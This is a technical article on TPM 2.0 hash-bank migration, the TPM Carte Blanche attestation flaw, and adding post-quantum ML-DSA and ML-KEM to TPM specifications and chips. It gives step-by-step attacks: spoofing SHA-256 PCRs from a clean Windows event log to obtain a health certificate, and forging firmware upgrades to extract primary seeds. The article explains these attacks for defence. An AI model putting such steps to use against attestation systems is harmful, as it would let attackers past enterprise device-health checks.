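A program written for the old format expects a digest immediately after the event type. In a new record, it would read the number of digests, an identifier and the first 14 bytes of the SHA-1 digest as a single digest. It would then read the next four bytes as the length of the description and look for the next record in the wrong place.

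The new log therefore begins with one record in the old format, which lists the algorithms in use and their digest lengths. With this list, a program can skip digests from a hash it does not support. Adding SHA-384 makes each record 50 bytes longer but does not require a third format.

The verifier also needs a new list of approved digests. It cannot convert its old one, because a file's SHA-256 digest cannot be calculated from its SHA-1 digest alone. Somebody has to find the original firmware images and hash them again, or ask their vendors to do so.

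On some PCs, the choice of hash also affects records kept outside the PCRs. The 2023 firmware profile lets firmware store measurements of details such as serial numbers in the TPM's permanent memory. The Trusted Computing Group says the manufacturer should set up this storage at the factory, using the strongest hash among the active banks. If the owner later switches banks, or a firmware update adds a hash, the manufacturer may have to set up the storage again.

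### TPM Carte Blanche

In 2021 Google disclosed a flaw in a PC on which this work had been only partly done. The Hacker News credits Chris Fenner, a Google software engineer, with discovering the flaw, which he named TPM Carte Blanche. It is catalogued as CVE-2021-42299, and its GCVE entry (2021) lists a publication date of 18 October 2021.

Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 was one of the first PCs with TPM 2.0. According to Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, when the tablet's SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks were both active, the firmware extended only the SHA-1 bank. After starting Ubuntu Linux on one of these tablets, Fenner found digests in the first ten SHA-1 registers but only zeros in the corresponding SHA-256 registers.

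Those zeros let an attacker write a boot history of their own choosing:

1. The attacker starts the tablet from a USB stick with a version of Linux that makes no measurements. The first 17 registers of the SHA-256 bank, numbers 0 to 16, stay at zero.
2. The attacker takes the event log of a clean Windows boot and extends the SHA-256 registers with its measurements, in the original order.
3. The registers now hold the values that a clean boot would have produced. The attacker asks the TPM for a quote over them, with the verifier's fresh challenge.
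4. The attacker sends the quote and the clean log to the verifier.

Every check succeeds because the TPM is genuine, the signature is valid, the log lists only approved components, and replaying the log gives the quoted values. Google built a tool that carried out this attack against Microsoft's Device Health Attestation service and obtained a certificate of good health. Companies use the service to decide whether a PC is safe to admit to their networks. The attack required no hash collision or broken key, so it would have worked just as well with a perfect hash function.

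Exploiting the flaw required control of a vulnerable tablet, either by its user or by somebody who had a few minutes alone with it. Its severity score was a moderate 5.6 out of 10. Microsoft's Surface Pro 4 and Surface Book were not affected, but other manufacturers' machines with similar firmware may have been.

The SHA-1 bank still held an accurate record, and the attacker could not have restored its registers to their clean values. A verifier that checked both banks would have detected the difference. But Google's attack needed only a quote over the SHA-256 bank, and someone configuring a verifier to prefer the stronger hash has no obvious reason to require the weaker one as well.

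A TPM 1.2 has only one bank, so it could not have ended up with one complete record and one blank one. Firmware could also fail to extend that single bank, and the same attack would then work. But every uncompromised machine of that model would send a quote full of starting values and fail its health check, so the manufacturer would probably notice before selling any. On the Surface Pro 3, software that used the SHA-1 bank, such as Windows 8, worked normally, which may be why nobody noticed the empty bank earlier.

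Firmware can prevent this by writing to every active bank. Google states that firmware must record its measurements in all of them. If the firmware lacks code for one of the hashes, it can turn that bank off for the next boot or cap its registers, as the Secure Launch developers proposed for SHA-384. Capping with a dummy value *c* changes an empty register from 0 to H(0 || c), and an attacker cannot extend it from there to the value of a clean boot, even if the bank uses SHA-1.

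This matters more with each hash the profile adds. Since at least the 2024 draft, a TPM with several banks must ship with both SHA-256 and SHA-384 active. If a PC maker combines a new chip with older firmware that supports only SHA-256, the SHA-384 bank will be blank after every boot unless the firmware caps it or turns it off. For chips with a single bank, the Trusted Computing Group changed the default from SHA-256 to SHA-384 in the version 1.07 draft, so the same firmware would have to select SHA-256 before it could record anything.

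### Removing SHA-1

SHA-1 was still mandatory in every new PC's TPM when the PC profile of September 2020 came out, although Leurent and Peyrin had already produced their chosen-prefix collision. The Trusted Computing Group could have made the hash optional years earlier, since every TPM 2.0 for PCs also supported SHA-256. It probably waited because Windows 8 and some firmware, such as the Surface Pro 3's, would not have worked with a chip that lacked SHA-1.

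Profile 1.07 applies only to chips that claim to follow it. The SLB 9672, for instance, still offered SHA-1 and 1,024-bit RSA keys in November 2024, and the new profile does not remove these options from chips already sold. Owners can turn off the SHA-1 bank on many machines with these chips, and verifiers can refuse quotes that use it.

The ban doesn't affect software that already uses SHA-256, which sends the same commands with the same identifiers and receives the same structures from the chip. Software that requests SHA-1 gets an error, and its developer can replace the SHA-1 identifier (0x0004) with the one for SHA-256 (0x000B) and allow for a longer digest. Getting rid of SHA-1 in TPM 1.2 had required a new specification, new chips and new software libraries. In TPM 2.0, the Trusted Computing Group did it without a TPM 3.0, by changing SHA-1's entry in the profile's table of algorithms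 from M (mandatory) to O (optional), and then to N (not allowed).

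## 2018 to 2026: Adding post-quantum signatures to the TPM 2.0 specification

Post-quantum algorithms tested TPM 2.0's design more than the earlier changes of hash and key size had. In version 185 of the library specification, published in March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group assigned three new algorithm identifiers, but it also had to add eight commands and allow for much larger keys and signatures. Signing data that comes from software required new commands, while quotes needed little more than a new identifier and key format.

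### Prototypes

FutureTPM, an EU-funded research project, set out to build a quantum-resistant TPM more than six years before NIST finished the first post-quantum standards. It ran from January 2018 to December 2020 and covered hardware, software and virtual TPMs, according to the ISG Smart Card and IoT Security Centre's *FutureTPM*. The team found candidates to replace every class of algorithm in existing TPMs, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The candidates included Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST later standardised with small changes as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

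The project's software emulation ran on a laptop-class processor, which is much more powerful than a TPM. Fiolhais and Sousa (2023), in *QR TPM in Programmable Low-Power Devices*, repeated the exercise on two smaller processors, an ARM Cortex-A7 at 900 MHz and a RISC-V U74 at 1.2 GHz. They used a version of IBM's software TPM that already included the new algorithms, and sent it commands from another program on the same board. These are their median times over 100 runs, in seconds:

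| Operation | RSA-2048 | P-256 | Kyber-768 | Dilithium III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a key (ARM) | 3.54 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| Sign (ARM) | 1.59 | 1.54 | – | 1.59 |
| Verify (ARM) | 1.52 | 1.55 | – | 1.55 |
| Decrypt (ARM) | 1.61 | – | 1.55 | – |
| Create a key (RISC-V) | 4.00 | 3.28 | 3.14 | 3.51 |
| Sign (RISC-V) | 3.22 | 3.17 | – | 2.98 |
| Verify (RISC-V) | 3.23 | 3.75 | – | 3.13 |
| Decrypt (RISC-V) | 3.29 | – | 3.14 | – |

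The times Fiolhais and Sousa measured look too uniform to support their conclusion that the new algorithms are about as fast as the old ones. Verifying an RSA signature normally takes a small fraction of the work of creating one, but the two times differ by less than 5% on the ARM board. The RISC-V processor took about twice as long as the ARM board, despite its higher clock speed. Most of each measurement was probably fixed overhead, such as passing commands between two programs compiled without optimisation. Only RSA key creation was clearly slower, because the search for primes added about two seconds on the ARM board.

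Memory is a firmer limit. Fiolhais and Sousa estimate that lattice-based algorithms need roughly ten times as much, because their keys are so much larger. They could not tell from their boards whether a cheap TPM has enough, since the RISC-V chip has 2 mebibytes of cache alone. They also did not test resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a key from a chip's timing or power use.

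The prototype avoided the problem that later forced the Trusted Computing Group to change the signing commands by hashing each message with SHA3-256 and then using the old command to sign the digest with Dilithium. It needed new commands for Kyber. *Project Petalite*, a prototype on a reprogrammable chip with a dedicated Dilithium circuit, added or modified TPM commands for Dilithium.

### Why the old signing command did not fit

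TPM2_Sign, the general signing command in TPM 2.0, takes a digest of at most 64 bytes. This suits RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, because software can hash a large file and send the TPM only the digest.

ML-DSA does its own hashing and includes the public key in the calculation. The manual page OpenSSL's *EVP_MD-ML-DSA-MU*, from a widely used cryptographic library, gives the formula:

μ = SHAKE256(tr || M′), with an output of 64 bytes

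M′ = 0x00 || length of ctx || ctx || message

SHAKE256 is a hash function whose output can have any length. The value *tr* is a hash of the public key, and *ctx* is an optional label for the signature's purpose.

The rest of the algorithm works with vectors whose entries are polynomials. The public key contains a matrix *A* and a vector *t* = *A*·*s*₁ + *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are secret and have small coefficients. Recovering them from *A* and *t* is a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for a quantum computer. To sign, the TPM

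1. picks a random vector *y* and computes *w* = *A*·*y*
2. hashes μ together with the leading digits of *w* to get a challenge *c*
3. computes *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁, and starts again with a new *y* if the result could reveal something about the secret

The signature consists mainly of *c* and *z*. A verifier computes *A*·*z* − *c*·*t*, which equals *w* − *c*·*s*₂. Because *c*·*s*₂ is small, the leading digits match those of *w* except for occasional carries, which extra bytes in the signature correct. The verifier hashes these digits with μ and checks that the result is *c*.

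The message affects the signature only through μ. If a program sent a file's SHA-256 digest to TPM2_Sign, the chip could treat those 32 bytes as the message and sign them, as the 2023 prototype did. But a standard ML-DSA verifier given the file would compute a different μ and reject the signature.

### Three ways to sign a long message

Version 185 lets software send the message itself through a sequence of commands. The software starts the sequence by naming a key, sends the data, and receives the signature at the end. The Trusted Computing Group says this works for messages of any size. The order of the inputs helps, because *tr* comes first and the TPM has the public key from the start. The *Full Release Overview* from wolfSSL, a company that writes cryptographic software for small devices, describes an example program that sends the message in one piece for signing and can split it for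 verification.

This is slow for long messages. Sending a 10-mebibyte file in 1,024-byte pieces takes 10,240 transfers, while TPM2_Sign needed one short digest.

A faster option is *external mu*, in which software computes μ outside the chip and sends the chip only that 64-byte value. The result is an ordinary ML-DSA signature, so verifiers need no changes. In a discussion on NIST's post-quantum mailing list (Schmieg, Costa and Sorce, 2024), Costa described the main goal as allowing "hashing at source", where the data already is.

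The disadvantage is that the TPM can't inspect the message it is signing. It detects imitations of its own statements by checking a message's first few bytes, which μ hides. If the TPM allowed external μ for an attestation key (AK), malware could write a false quote, compute its μ from the AK's public key and get the TPM to sign it. A TPM therefore has to refuse external μ for AKs, though an ordinary signing key can use it safely if its owner trusts the software that computes μ.

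With the third option, HashML-DSA, software hashes the message first and the TPM signs the digest. The formula for M′ changes:

M′ = 0x01 || length of ctx || ctx || identifier of the hash || digest

HashML-DSA is closest to how TPM2_Sign works, but the different first byte makes its signatures incompatible with ordinary ML-DSA, so a verifier has to support it explicitly. Some may not, because the mailing-list thread *PKCS#7 / CMS signed data content and PQC algorithms* was leaning in 2024 towards forbidding HashML-DSA in certificates and standardising external mu for them instead.

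HashML-DSA also loses some of ordinary ML-DSA's protection against collisions. If an attacker finds two files with the same ordinary digest, a HashML-DSA signature on one is valid for the other, whoever signs it. Ordinary ML-DSA puts a hash of the public key before the message, so the attacker has to prepare a separate collision for each key. This prefix protects less well than the fresh random values that shielded most uses of SHA-1 in TPM 1.2, because the attacker can look up the public key in advance. The difference hardly matters today with SHA-256 or SHA-384, because nobody knows how to find collisions for them.

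| Method | What the TPM receives | Signature it produces | Status in profile 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The whole message | ML-DSA | Required |
| External mu | 64 bytes computed by software | ML-DSA | Optional |
| HashML-DSA | A digest | HashML-DSA | Optional |

Profile 1.07 left the status of external mu unclear, and the Trusted Computing Group clarified it in August 2026. To work with every TPM that meets the profile, a program therefore has to send whole messages when using ML-DSA. An application that signs large files may be better off signing a short list of their digests as the message.

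In the December 2025 draft of the profile, the Trusted Computing Group marks the old commands, TPM2_Sign and TPM2_VerifySignature, as both mandatory and deprecated, so new chips must still include them but later profiles may drop them. Their replacements, TPM2_SignDigest and TPM2_VerifyDigestSignature, are also mandatory. They are useful even on a chip without HashML-DSA because they also handle RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and wolfSSL tests them with both.

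### New commands for ML-KEM

ML-KEM establishes a secret between two parties but doesn't encrypt a message that the sender chooses. The sender runs encapsulation on the recipient's public key and gets a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext. The recipient runs decapsulation on the ciphertext with the private key and gets the same secret. Both sides can then derive an AES key from it.

In RSA encryption, unlike in ML-KEM, the sender picks the secret and encrypts it. The elliptic-curve commands in TPM 2.0 expect points on a curve, which ML-KEM does not use. The Trusted Computing Group therefore added TPM2_Encapsulate and TPM2_Decapsulate. It defined them broadly enough to work with elliptic curves too, and wolfSSL has implemented that support, but the Trusted Computing Group says that profile 1.07 does not require it.

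A TPM uses ML-KEM mainly for the endorsement key (EK). When the EK is an ML-KEM key, a certificate authority can protect its challenge to the chip with a secret produced by encapsulation. Software calls TPM2_ActivateCredential, the command that opens the challenge, the same way as before.

Recorded traffic matters more here than it does for quotes, because an attacker may well want to read an old secret. The Trusted Computing Group says the benefit of an ML-KEM endorsement key is that data stays confidential even if someone records the encrypted traffic today and later gets a quantum computer.

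### What carried over from the 2014 design

Much of TPM 2.0 as it stood in 2014 needed few changes or none:

| Part of the design | Change for post-quantum algorithms |
|---|---|
| Algorithm identifiers | 0x00A0 for ML-KEM, 0x00A1 for ML-DSA, 0x00A2 for HashML-DSA |
| Templates for new keys | A parameter set instead of a key size or curve |
| Primary seeds | Same method of deriving keys |
| PCRs and the extend command | None |
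| TPM2_Quote | Same command, larger signature |
| Challenge to the endorsement key | Same commands, larger ciphertext |
| Signing data from software | New commands |
| Public-key encryption and key exchange | New commands for ML-KEM |
| Command and response buffers | Larger |

The problem with digests does not affect quotes, because the TPM builds the message itself and can compute μ and sign without any new command. Software still has to create an ML-DSA attestation key, and the verifier has to support the new signature.

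Primary seeds suit the new algorithms better than they suit RSA, whose key generation has to search for primes. According to wolfSSL, the TPM derives 32 bytes for an ML-DSA key, or 64 bytes for an ML-KEM key, from the seed and details of the template. The standard key-generation procedure then expands these bytes into the full key.

### Keys and signatures dozens of times larger

The largest ML-DSA signature is 48 times as long as one made with the curve P-384. The draft profile gives these sizes for the post-quantum algorithms, in bytes, with P-384 added for comparison:

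| Algorithm | Public key | Private key, expanded | Private key, stored as a seed | Signature or ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | 96 | 48 | – | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,560 | 32 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 4,032 | 32 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,896 | 32 | 4,627 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 2,400 | 64 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 3,168 | 64 | 1,568 |

wolfSSL's software TPM uses a 4,096-byte buffer for older algorithms, which is too small for a 4,627-byte ML-DSA-87 signature. wolfSSL doubles the buffer to 8,192 bytes for both ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87, explaining that neither signature fits in the smaller one with its headers. This seems wrong for ML-DSA-65, whose signature would leave 787 bytes free. The larger buffer may be a precaution or may serve other commands. The standard hardware interface also needed more capacity. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client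 Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* lists larger data transfers through the chip's command and response buffer as one of the main additions in version 1.07.

Storing private keys is not a problem. According to an IETF draft, NIST's ML-DSA standard lets a device keep only the seed and regenerate the private key when needed. This reduces the permanent storage for an ML-DSA-87 key from 4,896 bytes to 32.

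Working memory is harder to save. The draft profile requires room for at least three loaded keys, two of which may be ML-DSA keys of the largest size the chip supports. Two expanded ML-DSA-87 key pairs take 14,976 bytes, compared with 288 for two P-384 pairs. Signing also needs memory. For ML-DSA-87, the matrix *A* has 8 rows and 7 columns of polynomials with 256 coefficients each, so at 4 bytes per coefficient the matrix alone would fill 57,344 bytes. A small chip can generate one polynomial at a time from a short seed and discard it after use, but it must then regenerate the polynomials each time signing starts over.

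Certificates can't shrink to a seed, because a verifier needs the complete public key and the issuer's signature. The draft profile works out the size of a sample certificate for an ML-KEM-1024 key, signed with ML-DSA-87:

1,100 (standard fields) + 705 (application data) + 1,568 (public key) + 4,627 (signature) = 8,000 bytes

Software reads a TPM's permanent storage in pieces, and a chip may limit each piece to 512 bytes. At that limit, the sample certificate takes 16 reads, while the same certificate with a P-384 key and signature would be about 2,000 bytes and take four reads. TPM 1.2 chips usually had about 2 kilobytes of permanent storage in total, which is less than half the size of one ML-DSA-87 signature.

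### Storage requirements in the draft

The December 2025 draft requires a TPM to provide at least 11,026 bytes of general storage, divided among up to 68 entries, and another 6,896 bytes for permanent keys. A single entry must be able to hold 8,500 bytes. These minimums exclude the endorsement key certificates that the manufacturer installs, so a chip with an ML-KEM certificate may need 8 kilobytes more.

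Some of the draft's supporting figures are doubtful. Its example of how to use the general storage adds up to only 22 entries and 9,218 bytes. The example for permanent keys does add up to 6,896 bytes, but it allows 3,072 bytes for each of two RSA-3072 keys. An RSA-3072 key is 3,072 bits long, or 384 bytes, and storing one of its primes takes another 192 bytes. The Trusted Computing Group seems to have entered the number of bits as bytes. With 576 bytes for each key, the total would be 1,904. If this is a mistake, it doesn't harm users, because they get more storage than the example needs, but it could make chips slightly more expensive.

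The draft also lists the combined size of the public and private keys as 2,400 bytes for ML-KEM-512 and 3,488 bytes for ML-KEM-768, but the individual sizes add up to 2,432 and 3,584. The errata for the published profile do not change any storage requirement.

### The post-quantum minimum in profile 1.07

According to Infosecurity Magazine, almost 90 contributors worked on profile 1.07, from companies including Intel, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well as from governments and universities. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) presents the profile as the minimum for a TPM that a manufacturer calls PQC-ready. For the new algorithms, this means:

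- ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87 for signatures
- ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024 for key encapsulation
- the two commands for encapsulation and the new commands for signing and verification

The published text on ML-DSA contained an error. Its first sentence required ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87, but the next recommended "ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65, or ML-DSA-87". A manufacturer could have read this as permission to support only ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The Trusted Computing Group corrected the "or" in the recommendation to "and" in July 2026 and repeated the correction in August. Under the corrected text, a TPM should support all three versions and must support at least one of the larger two.

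The errata confirm that the encapsulation commands are mandatory in the published profile. They do not change the choice of ML-KEM versions, which comes from the December draft.

One compliant TPM may support only ML-DSA-65 and another only ML-DSA-87, so software that has to work with both must check which size the chip offers and be able to handle either. By contrast, every TPM that meets a recent profile supports the elliptic curve P-384.

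RSA and elliptic curves are still mandatory. If a manufacturer installs EK certificates, the draft requires at least one for a classical key, either RSA-3072 or P-384, and one for an ML-KEM key. Verifiers that do not yet support ML-KEM can keep using the classical certificate. But a verifier gains protection against quantum computers only when it stops accepting the classical certificate, because until then an attacker can attack the classical key.

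The manufacturer also needs to sign the certificate for an ML-KEM key with a post-quantum algorithm, or an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the certificate. The draft profile advises manufacturers to consider the strength and type of the algorithms their certificate authorities use, and leaves the detailed rules to the specification for EK certificates.

### Why the TPM does not sign with hash-based algorithms

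D'Onghia and Lioy consider hash-based signatures more suitable than ML-DSA where security has to last for a long time, because cryptanalysts have studied hash functions for longer and understand them better than the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. They still choose ML-DSA for quotes, mainly because a TPM has to sign them quickly.

LMS and XMSS have a more basic problem in a TPM. Each combines many one-time keys under a single short public key. A signature reveals part of the one-time key that made it, and if the signer reuses that key for a different message, an attacker may learn enough to forge a signature on a third. The signer therefore has to record which one-time keys it has used and must never lose that record.

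This conflicts with how a TPM 2.0 manages keys. The chip can delete a primary key and derive it again from the seed, but a newly derived LMS key would start again with its first one-time key. Software can also store an encrypted key on disk and load the same copy repeatedly, each time with the same outdated record. The TPM would need a permanent counter for every LMS key it had created, and would have to write to it before each signature. Flash memory wears out after many writes, and each LMS key has a limited supply of one-time keys. An LMS tree with 10 levels allows 1,024 signatures, which a TPM sending one quote an hour would use up in about six weeks.

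SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme that NIST standardised alongside ML-DSA, does not need such a record, but its signatures are an obstacle, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes. The smallest would barely fit into wolfSSL's enlarged buffer, and they offer a lower security level than ML-DSA-65. At the same level, the shortest SLH-DSA signature is 16,224 bytes, twice the size of the buffer. Signing and key generation are also slow. According to an earlier IETF draft, SLH-DSA has to build a tree of hashes to generate a key, while ML-DSA needs mostly fast polynomial arithmetic.

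FN-DSA, another lattice-based scheme, would have solved much of the size problem. Its signatures are only 666 to 1,280 bytes long, and D'Onghia and Lioy cite an experiment in which it signed and verified attestation evidence more efficiently than Dilithium. But NIST had not published the FN-DSA standard when they wrote in early 2026, and the scheme needs precise floating-point arithmetic, which many small chips lack.

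The objections to LMS and XMSS mostly don't apply when the TPM only checks signatures. A manufacturer that signs firmware can keep the record of used keys on its own well-protected equipment, and it signs perhaps a few dozen updates over a chip's lifetime. The chip needs only a public key of 32 to 64 bytes and code for a hash function. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore prefer hash-based signatures for verifying firmware, even though they chose ML-DSA for quotes.

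## 2022 to 2026: Getting post-quantum signatures into TPM chips

In February 2022, Infineon launched a TPM that checks its own firmware updates with a hash-based signature but still signs quotes with RSA or elliptic curves. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) added post-quantum algorithms to the TPM specification four years later. A Swiss company, SEALSQ, planned to release a TPM chip with ML-DSA and ML-KEM in November 2026. If they have enough memory, most TPMs already in PCs and servers could get these algorithms, but only through a firmware upgrade, which would be only as trustworthy as the signature that protects it.

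### How an attacker could forge an upgrade

If a TPM checks firmware updates with a built-in RSA or elliptic-curve key, an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could sign their own firmware. A manufacturer normally releases the same firmware file for every chip of a model, so the chips share one update key. Breaking that key could expose millions of machines, compared with one for an attestation key (AK).

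Having ML-DSA and ML-KEM in the chip would not prevent the attack:

1. The attacker calculates the manufacturer's private update key.
2. The attacker signs firmware that reveals the TPM's primary seeds, and installs it on a machine they control for a few minutes.
3. From the seeds, the attacker derives the chip's ML-KEM endorsement key (EK) and any other primary keys, including post-quantum ones.
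4. The attacker reinstalls the genuine firmware and can now impersonate the TPM from another computer.

An upgrade signed only with RSA can still be worth installing. In 2027, for example, probably nobody will be able to forge the signature, so the chip would receive genuine ML-DSA code. But the chip would still accept RSA-signed firmware afterwards unless the upgrade also replaced the old signature check, which is possible only if the checking code and the key are in rewritable memory. Waiting is riskier, because once quantum computers can forge RSA signatures, the TPM can no longer distinguish the manufacturer's upgrade from a forgery.

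### XMSS in Infineon's SLB 9672

Infineon's 2022 chip, the SLB 9672, checks updates with XMSS as well as a conventional algorithm. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) calls this an "additional check" and promises that the company can still update the chip if the standard algorithms are no longer trusted. If the chip requires both signatures, as this wording suggests, an attacker would have to forge both. Breaking the conventional algorithm with a quantum computer would not be enough, and neither would exploiting a mistake in the XMSS code while the conventional algorithm remains secure.

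XMSS builds its signatures from chains of hashes. To sign one hexadecimal digit, from 0 to 15, the signer starts with a random secret, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. The signature for the digit 5 is the secret hashed five times. The verifier hashes this value ten more times and checks that it matches the published result. Moving backwards along the chain would require inverting the hash function.

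Anyone can move forwards along a chain, so they could hash the signature for 5 once more to get a valid signature for 6. XMSS prevents this by also signing a checksum, calculated by subtracting each digit from 15 and adding the results. Raising a digit lowers the checksum, and to sign the lower checksum, an attacker would have to move backwards along at least one of the checksum's chains.

A 256-bit digest has 64 hexadecimal digits and the checksum needs three more, so the signature contains 67 hash values. These 67 chains form one of XMSS's one-time keys. A tree of hashes combines many such keys, and its root is part of the public key. For a tree with 10 levels, a signature takes

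4 (number of the one-time key) + 32 (random value) + 67 × 32 (chains) + 10 × 32 (path to the root) = 2,500 bytes

The chip checks the signature by following about 500 steps along the chains and ten in the tree. That is little work for a check a TPM does perhaps a few times in its life.

The XMSS check protects Infineon's firmware updates, but it does not give the owner a post-quantum key. According to Infineon's *OPTIGA TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx Datasheet* (2024), the chip follows revision 1.59 of the TPM 2.0 library specification, which the TCG published years before it added ML-DSA. An attacker with a quantum computer could therefore forge the chip's quotes without changing its firmware.

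Infineon's marketing can obscure this difference. In June 2026 the company announced that the SLB 9672 works with Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. The Quantum Insider's *Infineon Advances Post-Quantum Security for Robotics Applications* (2026) calls the pairing a "quantum-resilient root of trust", but lists support for NIST's post-quantum algorithms as part of Infineon's roadmap. The company's announcement, in AAP's *Infineon advances Physical AI security against quantum-era threats with certified TPM solution*, promises developers protection against "current and upcoming cryptographic threats", but a robot that uses this chip to prove what software it booted still depends on a classical signature.

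### PQC-ready and PQC-upgradeable

The TCG introduced two labels on 24 August 2026 to help buyers check such claims. A *PQC-ready* TPM meets version 1.07 of the profile for PCs. A *PQC-upgradeable* TPM does not yet meet the profile, but its manufacturer can securely upgrade it in the field so that it does. The TCG says the upgrade process itself must be quantum-safe.

The press release published the same day, Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026), omits that last condition and requires only "the capability to be upgraded". Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) repeats the shorter definition. A buyer who relies on it could accept a chip that checks its upgrades with RSA alone.

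The stronger label, PQC-ready, may not include the same condition. The Trusted Computing Group's December 2025 draft of profile 1.07 requires every TPM to support firmware upgrades but lets manufacturers use their own mechanism instead of the library's commands. It also recommends following NIST's guidelines on recovering from corrupted firmware. The clause on upgrades does not name a signature algorithm, and the Trusted Computing Group did not change it in the errata of August 2026. Unless the published profile added a requirement, a manufacturer could sell a new chip as PQC-ready even though a forged RSA signature would let an attacker replace its firmware, a weakness that would keep an older chip from qualifying as PQC-upgradeable.

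To be upgraded, an older TPM also needs enough memory for the larger keys and certificates. Its manufacturer must remove SHA-1 and 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some owners may still use.

The SLB 9672 can receive new firmware in a quantum-safe way, and Infineon gave it extra permanent memory for certificates and keys. But the company plans to introduce ML-DSA and ML-KEM with its next generation of TPM. Unless it also releases an upgrade to profile 1.07 for the SLB 9672, the chip will not be PQC-upgradeable as the TCG defines the term.

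Nobody seems to know how many installed TPMs can be upgraded. The TCG says more than a billion devices include its technologies, but that figure covers more than TPMs, and the group does not estimate how many could be upgraded. Surveying PCs would not easily produce a number either. Software can read which profile a TPM follows, which should be 0x00000107 for version 1.07. But none of the properties listed in the draft shows which algorithm the chip uses to check its firmware or whether it has room for an upgrade, so a buyer has to ask the manufacturer.

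In August 2026 the TCG was still updating its certification programme for profile 1.07, so for now buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's own claim that a TPM is PQC-ready. The TCG also warns that a PQC-ready TPM does not make the whole computer PQC-ready. A PC's secure boot, for example, might still check signatures with RSA.

### Certificates for an upgraded TPM

After an upgrade, a TPM can derive an ML-KEM endorsement key from its seed, but the manufacturer still has to certify it. Because each TPM has a different endorsement key, the manufacturer cannot include one certificate in the firmware file it sends to everyone.

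One solution is to prepare the certificate in advance. A manufacturer that knows the seed at the factory can calculate the future ML-KEM key on its own equipment, certify the public key, and store the certificate in the chip years before the firmware can use the key or the certificate.

The draft profile lets manufacturers make post-quantum EK certificates available through a field upgrade. In that case, the chip's EK credential includes an attribute, TCGPQCVersion, that specifies which firmware version makes them available. The attribute is probably meant for the classical certificate, which the verifier can read before the upgrade. If the chip's firmware is older than the specified version, the verifier can tell the owner to install the upgrade instead of rejecting the TPM as one that will never have a post-quantum identity.

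This arrangement probably won't help TPMs sold before 2026. The draft refers to version 2.7 or later of the rules for EK certificates, and the Trusted Computing Group published version 2.7 on 19 March 2026. Older certificates are unlikely to contain the new attribute, and a manufacturer may no longer have the seeds of chips it has sold, or may never have had them if the chips generated their own.

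For these chips, the manufacturer could run an online service that issues certificates after the upgrade:

1. The upgraded TPM derives its ML-KEM key and sends the public half to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer sends a challenge that only the owner of the chip's old, certified endorsement key can answer.
3. The TPM answers, and the manufacturer certifies the new key.

Once attackers can break RSA-2048, they can answer the challenge in software and obtain a valid certificate for an ML-KEM key that has never been in a TPM. The manufacturer would therefore have to close the service before that happens, and any TPM not upgraded by then would have no safe way to get a post-quantum identity remotely.

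Post-quantum certificates are large, but their size need not be an obstacle. The draft recommends, but does not require, that EK certificates be readable from the TPM, so a verifier could get them from the manufacturer's website instead.

A verifier may also want to know which firmware a chip is running, because an old version could contain a flaw that exposes keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes *firmware-limited* endorsement keys, which change whenever the firmware changes. The TPM's bootloader, a small program that runs before the main firmware, certifies each new key together with the firmware version. This could also limit the damage from a forged upgrade, if the forged firmware cannot obtain the genuine version's key and nobody can forge the bootloader's signature. The draft profile does not require TPMs to support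 these keys.

### Chips announced by late 2026

| Chip | Post-quantum algorithms | Availability | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLB 9672 | XMSS, only for its own updates | Since February 2022 | Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 |
| Infineon's next OPTIGA TPM | ML-DSA and ML-KEM | On the company's roadmap | None announced |
| SEALSQ QVault TPM | ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Planned for November 2026 | FIPS 140-3 and TCG certification under way |

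SEALSQ's chip was the closest to release. wolfSSL's *SEALSQ Announces wolfTPM Support for Its Post-Quantum TPM Technology* (2026), a joint announcement from September, describes it as on track to be the first TPM to ship with the new algorithms in silicon. According to Quantum Computing Report, the companies had already tested ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM encapsulation on physical chips. Samples and general availability were both planned for November, an ambitious schedule because customers usually need time to test samples before they order in quantity.

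It is less clear whether the QVault is PQC-ready in the TCG's sense. SEALSQ's product page, *QVault TPM*, lists EK certificates for RSA-2048, P-256 and P-384 but none for ML-KEM. The draft profile would require one, although SEALSQ could deliver it through a field upgrade. If the page is complete and up to date, the first chips will leave the factory able to create ML-KEM keys but without an ML-KEM EK certificate. The TCG certification that SEALSQ mentions may also cover an older profile at first, since the TCG had not opened certification for version 1.07 as of August.

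Certification can take a while even for an established manufacturer. The SLB 9672 got its FIPS 140-2 certificate in October 2022, eight months after its launch, and the datasheet lists a Common Criteria certificate from October 2024. Infineon's *Security Target for SLB9672_2.0 v16* (2026), which defines what the Common Criteria evaluators examine, has a revision history running from February 2021, a year before the launch, to February 2026. Customers who can buy only certified TPMs may therefore have to wait until well after a post-quantum chip first ships.

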